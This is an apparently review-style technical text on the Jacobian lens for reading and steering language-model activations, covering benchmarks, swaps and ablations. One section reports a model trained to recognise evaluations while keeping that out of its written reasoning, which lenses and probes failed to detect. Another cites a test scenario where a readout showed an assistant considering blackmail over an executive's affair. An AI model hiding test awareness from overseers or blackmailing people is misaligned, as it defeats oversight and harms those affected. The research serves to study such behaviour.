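To test the Jacobian lens, Ostrow and colleagues built a task with hidden variables whose best predictor they could write down. Three variables each move independently around a ring of eight places. At every step, a variable continues its normal movement with probability λ, its *persistence*, and otherwise jumps to a random place. On average, one token in five reveals all three positions, and the rest are blank. Good predictions therefore require remembering the last revealed positions and giving them less weight as time passes.

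The ideal predictor is a *Bayes filter*, which updates its estimate m of a variable's next position as follows:

- after a blank token, m_t = α m_{t−1}
- after a token that reveals the position, m_t = α φ

Here φ represents the position as a point on the unit circle, written as a complex number. The size of α is the persistence multiplied by a constant for random drift, and its angle θ is the variable's normal movement per step. A revealed position affects the estimate τ steps later by a factor of α^{τ+1}, unless another token has revealed the positions in the meantime. If ε is the probability of a reveal, summing these effects over all later steps gives the lens's gain for that variable,

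|α| r / |1 − r e^{iθ}|, where r = |α|(1 − ε)

For variables that do not move along the ring, the formula gives gains of 0.82, 1.23 and 1.50 at persistences of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, so the lens should rank the most persistent variable first. Ostrow and colleagues tested this on two-layer transformers that predicted about as well as the Bayes filter. They used regression to find each variable's direction in the residual stream, then compared these directions with the lens's singular vectors. They used the hidden variables only for this comparison, not to compute the lens. In every training run, the lens ranked the variables in the predicted order.

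A variable that moves should rank lower, because its effects on later tokens partly cancel. Variables with equal persistence that moved zero, two and four places per step were ranked correctly in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. The formula also predicts that a stationary variable should outrank one that has a persistence of 0.95 and moves a quarter of the ring per step, once the stationary variable's persistence exceeds about 0.65. Across 220 transformers with various settings, the ranks switched at persistences within about 0.07 of the predicted values. This is good agreement for a formula that describes the Bayes filter rather than the transformers.

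#### Frequency-shifted lenses

Ostrow and colleagues used the same task to test their frequency-weighted lenses, or *ω-J-lenses*, which multiply the Jacobian at each lag τ by e^{−iωτ} before averaging. In the formula for the gain, this replaces θ with θ − ω. At a persistence of 0.9, the gains are:

| movement of the variable per step | standard lens (ω = 0) | ω = quarter turn | ω = half turn |
|---|---|---|---|
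| none | 1.23 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| quarter turn | 0.40 | 1.23 | 0.40 |
| half turn | 0.29 | 0.40 | 1.23 |

Each lens gives the highest gain to the variable that moves at that lens's frequency, and the transformers followed the same pattern. The evidence comes only from this toy task, and the transformer results come from a single training run.

#### A variable that the average hides

In another version of the task, a sign in the previous token determined whether the next token showed a variable's true state or the opposite one. If the two signs are equally common, the state's effects on the prediction cancel when averaged. For the Bayes filter, the lens therefore has no gain for this variable, even though the best predictions require it. A low rank in the lens is poor evidence that a variable is unimportant.

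In the transformers, the variables again ranked in the predicted order, but the results were noisier. The variable that should have vanished had a much more consistent effect across contexts than in the Bayes filter. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to learn representations that work the same way in every context. Some of the lens's directions also matched other information the network needed, such as the sign itself and whether the current token revealed the states.

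These experiments show that the lens can find known hidden variables and that the theory predicts which ones it will rank highly. But the researchers knew how many variables there were, and each non-blank token listed their states directly. In a language model, the lens labels its directions with words, and the ring task does not test whether such labels are correct.

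## Reading tests: whether coordinates name the model's intermediate steps

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) produces lists of plausible words, which are easy to over-interpret. To check them, experimenters need prompts for which they already know the intermediate steps the model must work out to answer. Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of such prompts and used them to compare the J-lens with two older readouts, the logit lens and the tuned lens.

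### Six sets of prompts

The sets cover two-step factual questions ("multihop"), associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typos. In each case the intermediate concept is a single token. The researchers chose one token position per prompt and looked at how each lens ranked the vocabulary there at each layer.

An intermediate counts as recovered at k if any layer ranks it among the top k tokens, and *pass@k* is the fraction of intermediates recovered. If "Mars" ranks 40th in most layers and third in one, it counts as recovered for k = 3 and above. To get a single score, the researchers plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1. Moving an intermediate's best rank from 100 to 10 then raises the score as much as moving it from 10 to 1.

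The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. It beat the logit lens by a substantial margin on the multilingual, arithmetic, poetry and typo prompts, but only modestly on the multihop and association prompts. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. The narrow margin on multihop matters because two-step questions, such as the one about the spider's legs, are the usual demonstration of the J-lens. The logit lens achieves much of the same result without any fitting, and Gurnee and colleagues themselves call it very useful in practice.

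The scoring may hide part of the difference between the lenses, because a lens needs only one good layer to get credit. A lens that shows the intermediate step only near the end of the network scores the same as one that shows it from the middle onwards. On a question that requires identifying Mars to reach the answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58 per cent of the network's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The researchers picked this prompt to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common it is.

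*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, attributes most of the J-lens's lead to its inclusion of effects on later positions. Variants that measure only the effect on the current position beat the logit lens only slightly. The reviewer's example is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Models retrieve facts about Jordan at the token "Jordan", before the prompt mentions a sport. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word there but may well appear later, and the J-lens includes that later effect.

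Ten sequences were enough to beat both older readouts, and increasing the number to a thousand brought only modest gains. Each sequence of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs of a source position and an equal or later target position, so an average over ten sequences covers more than 80,000 Jacobians, though many of them will be similar.

### Predicting the next token is a different task

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the inventors of the tuned lens had found that the logit lens was biased towards some tokens and failed completely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. They addressed this by fitting each layer to the model's final output. When Gurnee and colleagues scored the lenses on agreement with the model's own next-token probabilities, the tuned lens was the best at every depth. The J-lens was the worst, and through most of the network it matched the model's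 output less closely than even the uncorrected logit lens.

The same training explains why the tuned lens does badly on intermediate steps. If the next token is "red", any probability the lens gives to "Mars" raises its loss. On the Mars question, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent of the model's depth onwards. Gurnee and colleagues think the lens uses early signals to predict what kind of token the answer will be, then outputs the most likely token of that kind in every later layer. "Mars" appeared in some layers, but lower in the ranking.

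Two of the six sets, association and poetry, put the tuned lens at a particular disadvantage. In these prompts, the next token at the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to predict that token should show punctuation. Its near-zero scores there are weak evidence on whether the activations contain the concept.

The invited review gives an argument for derivatives over regression. A regression estimates what the final layer will contain when a middle layer contains "basketball", including whatever later layers usually compute from it and whatever tends to accompany it. A derivative measures what the model would be more likely to output, on an arbitrary prompt, if "basketball" were very slightly stronger. The reviewer argues that such a small change sets off no further processing, so the result is mostly the word "basketball".

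That seems to be only part of the explanation. If a neuron that turns "Mars" into "red" is already active on a prompt, the derivative passes through it, however small the change. Averaging over the corpus probably keeps "red" out of the readout, because most texts don't involve the colour of a planet, so the neuron is inactive on them and adds nothing to the mean. A Jacobian computed from the Mars prompt alone might also give "red" instead of "Mars".

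### A sum with two intermediate results

Arithmetic is a stricter test because the intermediate results have to appear in a fixed order. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. The model has to compute 21 and then 42.

They tracked the rank of all three numbers at the last token. None appeared in roughly the first third of the network. The three then rose together until about 71 per cent of depth, where they separated and 21 ranked first. The number 42 ranked first at about 79 per cent, and 49 only in the final layers. Every lens shows the next token in the final layers, so the evidence for intermediate steps comes from 21 and 42, which the model never outputs.

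Gurnee and colleagues report results for only 25 evenly spaced layers, so the gap between 21 and 42 is about two measurement steps. The reviewer therefore doubts that the division is as sharp as it looks in the plot, but still considers this one of the most convincing results in the paper. A later experiment that changed the activations gave the same depths.

Another arithmetic prompt shows that the lens can display numbers the model is not about to write. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the readout showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven". It switched to the next piece of the word only in the last layers.

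### Where the readouts make sense

In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts are coherent from about 38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth. In earlier layers, the lens's scores over the vocabulary look random, with excess kurtosis near zero, and the top word at one position is hardly more likely than chance to be the top word at nearby positions. Near the start of the coherent range, the scores begin to concentrate on a few words, which often persist across positions. Near the end of the range, the readout turns into a prediction of the next token.

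All of these statistics come from the lens, so the early boundary could be an artifact of it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a check without the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about 38 per cent of depth, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. The model's processing does change at that depth, at least for country names, but a better lens might still be able to read something in earlier layers.

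#### About 25 vectors and a tenth of the variance

To estimate how many J-lens vectors are active at once, the researchers rebuilt each activation from a growing number of them and compared the improvement with that from random directions. In the median case, after about 25 vectors, the next J-lens vector helped no more than a random one would. In the first third of the network, the number was close to zero. The same comparison gives the 10 per cent ceiling on the J-space's share of the variance, which includes only the variance that J-lens vectors explain beyond what an equal number of random directions would.

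Sparse autoencoder features give similar evidence. Gurnee and colleagues counted the features whose directions the lens maps sharply onto a few words, excluding those that only trigger the next token. Their share of the dictionary peaked at about 15 per cent. Many of the rest track syntax and bookkeeping, such as the loop variable in a countdown loop or the first digit of a page range in a citation.

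The number of active vectors overstates the number of separate thoughts, because reading one word also activates vectors for related words. After the model had read "shark" in a list, the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". The researchers tested this with lists of 80 words, counting a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 in any of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at once, and a single layer showed one or two. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached.

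Pass@k can count an intermediate step as recovered when the readout only shows a group of related words. If a question about Mars brings up the names of many planets, "Mars" will count as recovered at k = 10 even if the model has not yet selected a planet. The same can happen with numbers. At the end of a 40-character line, the readout of a model counting characters included "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". A first-place rank is much harder to explain this way, which is another reason to take the first-place ranks of 21 and 42 in the arithmetic prompt seriously.

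### Results from other models

The reviewer, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, rebuilt the comparison for Qwen 3.6 27B with new prompts and a lens computed from 25 sequences. The multilingual and typo results replicated. Association scored poorly, but the reviewer counts it as a success because the test accepted only one answer and related words ranked much higher than others. Multihop results were weak and hard to interpret, and poetry and arithmetic failed. The reviewer suspects experimenter error or a less capable model. Even so, the replication didn't reproduce the most persuasive readout from Claude.

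Yan and colleagues had some success with both kinds of prompt on the smaller Qwen3-8B, though they did not compare their results with a logit lens. They wanted to improve the J-lens by averaging over only the few position pairs with the largest Jacobians. They scored each version by counting the combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate appeared in the top ten.

| position pairs in the average | average over six sets | multilingual | arithmetic | multihop |
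|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 18.71 | 40.07 | 12.82 | 16.58 |
| largest 20% | 22.14 | 48.40 | 17.36 | 16.35 |
| largest 10% | 22.00 | 47.38 | 18.26 | 15.78 |
| largest 1% | 16.45 | 31.56 | 11.82 | 13.26 |
| same position only | 17.07 | 33.61 | 12.75 | 13.28 |
| different positions only | 15.02 | 30.44 | 6.24 | 16.75 |

Filtering improved the average score but not the multihop score. The measure also increases with the number of places where a token appears, so a lens that shows "Mars" in 20 places scores twice as high as one that shows it in 10, even though their pass@k might be equal. The last two rows are relevant to the reviewer's point about later positions. Multihop prompts depend most on later positions, while arithmetic loses half its score without the same-position effects. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) also reports that the filtered lens showed fewer irrelevant tokens and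 revealed some intermediates earlier.

How much the Jacobian adds also varies with the architecture. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that run the same layers repeatedly. While one model described a sport without naming it, the J-lens gave the sport's name a probability of 0.54 in a middle layer where the logit lens showed only fragments of punctuation. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already showed the right word weakly throughout, and the J-lens showed it more strongly. These are single examples, chosen as typical of each model.

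#### Facts that a model does not state

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tested the lenses on Minerva-7B, an Italian–English model. They built false statements into 125 prompts, such as "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" The model answered 29 of them incorrectly. For each error, the researchers checked whether the true name still appeared in the top ten of the readout.

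| depth | found by J-lens | found by logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 14 | 12 |
| 35–61% | 23 | 20 |
| 61–94% | 25 | 21 |
| 94–100% | 17 | 15 |

The J-lens found more names at every depth, but the differences are small. Between 61 and 94 per cent of the network's depth, it found four names that the logit lens missed and missed none that the logit lens found, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.125). Those four names ranked eighth or ninth with the J-lens and between 17th and 21st with the logit lens, so a cutoff of 25 would have counted them for both. In the first third of the network, the J-lens found six names that the logit lens missed and missed four that the logit lens found, which looks more like noise than a real advantage.

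A prompt that mentions a capital and France might bring up "Paris" by association alone. Davide and Collovà found that a linear probe wrongly flagged four or five of 20 prompts with true premises, but they give no false-positive rate for the lenses.

#### Recognising a test

Models sometimes recognise that a prompt is an evaluation without saying so. Gurnee and colleagues measured this recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 by comparing the lens's scores for "fictional" and "simulation" with its scores for a hundred unrelated words. They took their labels from a natural-language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description. The lens score separated the positions the autoencoder flagged from the others with an AUC of 0.853. But the labels also come from an interpretability tool, and the reviewer warns that both methods rely on the structure of the model's embedding space, so their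 agreement is less independent than it looks.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) used behaviour as the label instead. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to leave the subject out of its written reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model produced it. They tested 22 J-lens readouts, ten linear probes and a model trained to answer questions about activations. None consistently did better than chance.

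This is a serious failure for a proposed use of the lens, but the lens may not be the only cause. The researchers computed the lens on the original model, and further training could have changed the relevant directions. The symbol also tracks a particular kind of recognition. When a system prompt told the model it belonged to the family that uses the symbol, the model produced § on 99.7 per cent of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Words such as "fictional" suit a staged scenario better than an exam question.

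### Concepts without a token

Because the J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tested it on 126 multihop prompts whose intermediate steps were words of one to four tokens. It did well on single-token words and much worse as the words got longer, and averaging the scores of a word's tokens did not help. The template lens, which finds a word's direction from passages that lead up to it, did about equally well at every length, but a few irrelevant words keep appearing in its readouts.

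An *oracle lens* goes further by producing short phrases. One trained model proposes phrases, another turns each phrase into a direction, and the first learns to choose phrases whose directions rebuild the activation. In a test scenario in which an AI assistant discovers an executive's affair, the J-lens showed the fragment "black" where the oracle lens gave "blackmail him by revealing". The oracle lens takes far more compute than the other lenses because it requires training two extra models.

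What the J-lens can name thus depends partly on which words and phrases happen to be single tokens in the model's vocabulary. Qwen's tokenizer has single tokens for Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean" and "this sentence". The reviewer's group noticed these tokens in J-lens readouts of ambiguous text, such as crossword clues and lines of verse. A model with an English vocabulary might represent the same thing, but its J-lens would have no single token for it.

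The readout is also an unordered list, so it doesn't show how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question about how many legs a spider has or from a story about eight spiders. At some positions, even in the middle layers, the top words make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues can't say whether these are noise, concepts without a single-token name or content they failed to recognise, and they haven't measured how often this happens.

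Early layers remain the hardest to interpret. In Minerva-7B, the true name first entered the J-lens's top ten at a median of 16 per cent of depth, far earlier than the results from Claude suggest. At that depth, the readout for a question about the Mona Lisa already included the names of other painters. This may be the same neighbourhood effect as in the animal lists, where the model retrieves several candidates before it selects one.

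### From readable to used

A concept that can be read from a model's activations need not affect its answer. Davide and Collovà trained a linear probe to distinguish true premises from false ones, and it reached 77 per cent accuracy at 32 per cent of the model's depth. Removing the probe's direction corrected none of the 25 errors in which the J-lens had found the true name, while removing the J-lens direction for the false name corrected 11. The comparison is weakened because they removed the probe's direction between 61 and 94 per cent of depth, where the probe's accuracy had fallen to about 61 per cent. The result still shows that a direction can carry information about an error even when removing that direction doesn't correct it.

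A word can also be missing from the readout even though the model has the corresponding information and is using it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The model supplied one, "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout. When they asked which part of speech came next, adjective-related words appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model had used the grammatical information both times.

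There is more reason to expect causal relevance from the J-lens than from a probe, because the J-lens consists of derivatives. But those derivatives are averaged over other texts, so a given activation gets the same score for "Spanish" whether or not the later layers use that direction. Finding out what the direction does on a particular prompt requires changing the activation there and running the rest of the model.

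## Intervention tests: whether changing a coordinate changes the answer

Most intervention tests with the Jacobian lens use coordinate swaps, which replace h with h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h holds the activation's coordinates on two J-lens vectors and σ exchanges them. For the question about the animal that spins webs, suppose the coordinates are 5 on "spider" and 1 on "ant". Then σ(c) − c is (−4, 4), so the swap subtracts four times the "spider" vector and adds four times the "ant" vector. A swap therefore steers the activation from one concept towards the other, with a strength equal to the gap between the coordinates. If both coordinates are near zero, the swap changes almost nothing.

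Gurnee and colleagues apply the swap at every token position and across a band of layers. They also clamp the coordinates at their exchanged values, because exchanging them again at the next layer would undo the first swap. This clamped swap changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6".

Two of their other examples are harder to explain as a direct push towards the answer. After "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote a second line ending in "the coming fight". When the direction for "fight" was swapped for the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme. Another prompt listed earlier choices between A and B, ending in A, and told the model that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The model chose A again after the happy outcome and switched to B after the sad one. Exchanging the directions for words such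 as "repeat" and "switch" reversed both choices, even though the directions for the letters were not swapped.

### Two-step questions

The researchers ran a larger test on 50 factual questions, each with a known intermediate concept. They swapped each intermediate for a random alternative from the same category and counted a success only if the answer implied by the alternative ranked first. The swap succeeded on 54 per cent of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

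Swapping in the "ant" vector could change the answer to "6" simply because that vector contained some of the direction for "6". To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers ("8" for "6") and varied the layers at which they applied each swap. If the intermediate's vector worked only through such an answer component, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5's successful trials, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier in the network.

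*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* considers a subtler alternative. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might retrieve a general "Frenchness" and add a "capital city" direction to get "Paris". Adding a "country" direction instead would give "France". The model would never work out "France" on the way to "Paris", but swapping the "France" vector would still change the answer because it would change the Frenchness. In that case, swapping "Paris" should work about as well as swapping "France" at every depth. In Claude's middle layers, swapping "France" worked much better, so the review considers this explanation unlikely there.

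Arithmetic gives stronger evidence because the same number can have different roles in a calculation. Gurnee and colleagues swapped numbers and operations in Sonnet 4.5 while it worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which is 49.

| swap | calculation implied | answer implied | result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 | 70 became the top answer |
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 | 133 became the top answer |
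| "doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 | 70 became the top answer |
| 4 or 17 → another number | changed first sum | varies | almost no effect |
| 7 → another number | changed last sum | varies | implied answer rose, but 49 stayed first |

Inserting 63 produced 70 or 133, depending on which intermediate it replaced. A "63" vector that only contained part of an answer's direction would push towards the same answer in both cases. The failure with 4 and 17 suggests that the model does the first addition with other directions. The test covers one calculation in one model, but it comes closer than the spider example to showing that a coordinate works as a variable.

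The researchers also confirmed the order of the steps without using the lens. In Opus 4.5, they took the average activation over prompts whose first intermediate was some other number, subtracted the average over prompts where it was 21, and added the difference at a single layer. Adding it at around 71 per cent of the model's depth changed the answer, but adding it much earlier or later had no effect. The same test worked at around 79 per cent for 42 and only in the last few layers for 49. These are the depths at which the J-lens ranked each number first. The averages involve no derivatives, so the agreement is good evidence that the lens located real steps.

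### Splitting a concept into two parts

These swaps show that J-lens directions can change answers, but other directions for the same concepts might work equally well. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by finding a direction for each concept without the lens and splitting it into two parts.

For an intermediate such as China, the researchers collected prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it. They averaged the activations and subtracted the average over all the intermediates to get a direction for China. They then used gradient pursuit to split this direction into a J-space part, built from up to 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance.

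The researchers ran a similar test on verbal reports. The model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Replacing "Soccer" with "Rugby", for example, made it answer "Rugby". The researchers used 14 categories and chose replacements that were not among the model's ten likeliest answers. For this test, they computed each concept direction by taking the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" followed by the concept, then subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part used 16 vectors and held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance.

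| direction used for the swap | two-step questions: new answer ranks first | verbal report: new item reaches top five |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 60% | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept direction | 61% | 59% |
| remainder | 28% | 5% |
| remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | 6% | 0% |

The last row gives the result of a test of how the remainder affects the answer. A later layer might detect "France" in the remainder and write it into the J-space, which would then change the answer. To block this route, the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their values from the normal run, at every layer and position. The remainder's success rate on two-step questions fell from 28 to 6 per cent, so most of its effect seems to depend on the J-space.

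The verbal-report result follows partly from how J-lens vectors are defined. The vector for "Rugby" is a direction that tends to make the model say "Rugby", so it should work better than most other directions when the task is to name a sport. The two-step result is less circular, because the vector for "France" tends to produce "France" and the correct answer is "Paris". Later layers amplify J-lens directions more than most others, which may partly explain the verbal-report gap. Differences in the size of the changes don't explain it, because the researchers rescaled all the changes in that test to the same magnitude.

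The clamp is harder to interpret because it keeps the old concept in the J-space at full strength while preventing the new one from entering. If the model combines evidence from both parts, the clamped coordinates would still support the original answer and make the remainder look weaker than it is. A better check would be to set the old concept's coordinates to their average values. Clamping the same number of unrelated J-lens coordinates wouldn't settle this, because those coordinates don't support the old answer.

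A related experiment added a concept instead of exchanging two. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they added the "lightning" vector throughout the user's message, the model named lightning only when it reached the point in its reply where it identified the thought. Across 100 concepts, the J-space part worked nearly as often as the J-lens vectors. The remainder rarely worked, even at several times the strength.

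### Where swaps fail

If a coordinate represents "France" for the whole model, swapping it should change the answer to any question about France. Gurnee and colleagues tested 16 types of question, four each about countries, months, animals and number words. For example, they swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The expected answer ranked first after 76 of the 192 swaps.

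Success rates differed widely between categories. Swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. In the remaining 96 trials, which used months or animals, swaps succeeded 34 times, more often with months. When a swap failed, the original answer usually still ranked first, although the answer expected from the swap often appeared lower in the ranking.

Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes from 76 to 101. In the spider example, a double-strength swap would subtract eight times one vector and add eight times the other, instead of four times each, changing the coordinates from 5 and 1 to −3 and 9. The model may never produce such values on its own, and a change that large can also affect the output through *dormant directions*, which influence the output when altered but play no part in normal processing. The additional successes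 are therefore weaker evidence than the first 76.

Swaps mostly failed where the concept's J-lens vector was only weakly present in the activation. This follows from the formula, since a small coordinate gives a small swap. Countries had the highest cosine similarity with their vectors, and number words had the lowest. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for number tokens. The arithmetic swaps show a similar pattern. Exchanging the computed values 21 and 42 worked, but exchanging the 4 and 17 given in the prompt did not.

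A swap's success rate also depends partly on how resistant the original answers were to change, as well as on the direction. In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest push along a J-lens vector that changes an answer. They used the token that most often ranked first in the readouts of the last ten layers, and steered both towards and away from it. On trivia questions, the push needed to change Llama-3.1-8B's answer averaged about 15 per cent of the activation's length when the answer was correct and 5 per cent when it was wrong. Correct answers needed larger pushes on average in all three models and all five question sets, though the size of the push predicted errors only moderately well (AUC between 0.56 and 0.75).

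### Tasks that a swap leaves unchanged

The same swap can affect one task but not another. Exchanging "Spanish" for "French" changed Sonnet 4.5's explicit answers about a Spanish passage but not the language of its continuation. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that fluent continuation doesn't depend on the J-space. However, they applied this swap only to the tokens of the question or instruction. The passage kept its original activations, so attention could still carry information about its language.

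Another experiment avoids this problem by swapping at every position. The researchers gave the model text with lines of roughly equal width, and their swap turned every count in the forties into the corresponding count in the sixties. When they asked how many characters a line had, the answer changed from "46" to "65". When they asked for the first letter of that number, the answer changed from "F" to "S". But when the model continued the text, it broke its lines at the same width as before. The results were similar across 11 passages.

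Number words were almost absent from the J-lens readout during continuation, so the swap had little to exchange. The readout had already shown that the model can track line width without these coordinates, and the swap's failure to move the line breaks adds little to that. The same information moved into J-lens directions when a question required it, which is more informative.

The role of a J-lens vector can also change with depth. In one experiment, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implied France, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector between 75 and 92 per cent of the model's depth made it less likely to answer "France" in both cases. Removing the vector between 38 and 54 per cent barely affected the model's ability to name France when it was supposed to, but made it about five times as likely to answer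 "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. As a control, a change of the same size along the vector of another concept from the same category caused significantly fewer such errors. The early coordinate apparently helps the model keep track of which answer to avoid. The experiment covered 63 sentences, and the model had answered both versions of each correctly before the intervention.

### Steering along a principal component

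Changing a model's activations along some directions, including ones that PCA finds, changes the language of its continuation. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, recorded activations from seven open models on thousands of sentences in two languages. For each layer, Srivastav selected whichever of the first 150 principal components best separated the languages. The intervention shifts activations along this component by a multiple of the average gap between the two languages.

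In Qwen 3.5-2B, a push at layer 18 of five times the natural gap turned English output into text that was 99.4 per cent Chinese characters, compared with 2.7 per cent for a random push of the same length. In the other direction, steering reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89 per cent to 0.1 per cent, while the random push left it at 86.6 per cent. Five times the natural gap is a very large change, but in one case a push equal to the gap, at layer 20, switched the same model completely from Spanish to Chinese with little repetition.

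PCA supplied 150 candidate coordinates, and Srivastav used language labels to choose the one for language. The result shows that a principal component can have a strong and specific causal effect, but it provides little evidence about whether ordering components by variance puts the important ones first. In the one comparison between methods, the component did better than contrastive activation addition, a standard steering method that builds its directions from contrasting examples. With changes of similar size, the success rates into Chinese were 24.5 per cent for the component and 11.2 per cent for contrastive activation addition. Into English, they were 47.5 and 25.2 per cent.

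Removing the component had a much smaller effect than pushing along it. In early and middle layers, Chinese output stayed close to its normal 89 per cent. At the final layer it fell to 17.6 per cent, but by then the model has little left to do except choose words. Srivastav therefore describes the component as a useful part of a more distributed representation, without claiming it is strictly necessary.

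Steering also had side effects. On 200 school science questions, a moderate push made the model reason in Chinese 98 per cent of the time and lowered its accuracy from 92 to 80.5 per cent, mostly because of badly formatted answers. A strong push produced Chinese every time but no valid answers. Both pushes changed the output as predicted, so a test that counted only Chinese characters would have rated the strong push a success.

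### Removing the J-space

Swaps test one concept at a time. To test the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position and layer. They kept the components for any token that was among the model's ten most likely next tokens in a normal run, so that the ablation would not simply delete the answer. The light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers. As a control, they removed random directions over the medium range.

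Deleting random directions is a weak control unless it changes the activation by the same amount as the deletion being tested. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, ten random directions account for an average of about 0.24 per cent of an activation's squared length. The most active J-lens vectors account for more, because the method selects them for being active. An unmatched random control can rule out that deleting any ten directions would be equally harmful, but it can't show that J-lens directions matter more than other equally active ones.

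The heavy version of the ablation reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On ordinary text, the ablation disturbed most next-token predictions far less. The predictions it changed often depended on an inference from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The model still wrote fluently but gave a more generic continuation.

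The researchers then tested the model on 14 tasks. Even the heavy version had almost no effect on multiple-choice exam questions, sentiment classification, grammar judgements, finding the odd one out, or extracting an answer from a passage. But it reduced performance on translation, summaries, sonnets, analogies, trivia, a simple cipher and two-step questions to well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer at once.

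Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning and more automatic processing. But the tasks also differ in the kind of answer they require. In most of the unaffected tasks, the model chooses from given options or copies from the text, while in most of the others it has to produce new words. For example, both the exam questions and the trivia test factual recall, but only the trivia requires the model to produce the answer itself. The ablation spares only the ten most likely candidates for the next token, so it may also remove words the model would have needed soon afterwards. The maths results count against this as a complete explanation, because written working requires more text than a short answer and yet held up better.

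### Comparing the lenses by causal effect

The J-lens was better than the logit lens and tuned lens at revealing intermediate concepts, and Gurnee and colleagues found that its directions also had larger effects on the model's output. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output probabilities about twice as much, by KL divergence, as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. J-lens swaps also changed the top answer substantially more often in all three Claude models. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe the other two lenses as primarily decoding tools, largely unsuited to interventions.

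The template lens, which uses average activations instead of derivatives, complicates this conclusion. Swapping the templates for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". On 112 swaps, the J-lens did much worse with multi-token words than with single-token ones, while the template lens worked about equally well for both. For single-token words, the template lens did slightly better than the J-lens on this set of questions and slightly worse on the original 50. Researchers can therefore find directions with this much causal effect without computing derivatives, although the template formula approximates an average gradient.

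Davide and Collovà found no advantage for the J-lens over the logit lens when they intervened on Minerva-7B. They took the 25 errors in which the J-lens had found the true name and removed various directions at every position in layers 19 to 29 of 32.

| direction removed | answers corrected | answers changed in any way |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vector for the false name | 11 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| random direction of equal length | 0 | 7 |
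| J-lens vector for an unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| J-lens vector for the true name | 0 | 12 |
| linear probe for true and false premises | 0 | 3 |

Two people judged the answers for the false-name and random directions without knowing which direction had produced them. Removing the false name's vector made three answers worse and only partly improved five. Removing the true name's vector changed about half of the answers but corrected none, so a general disturbance does not explain the 11 corrections.

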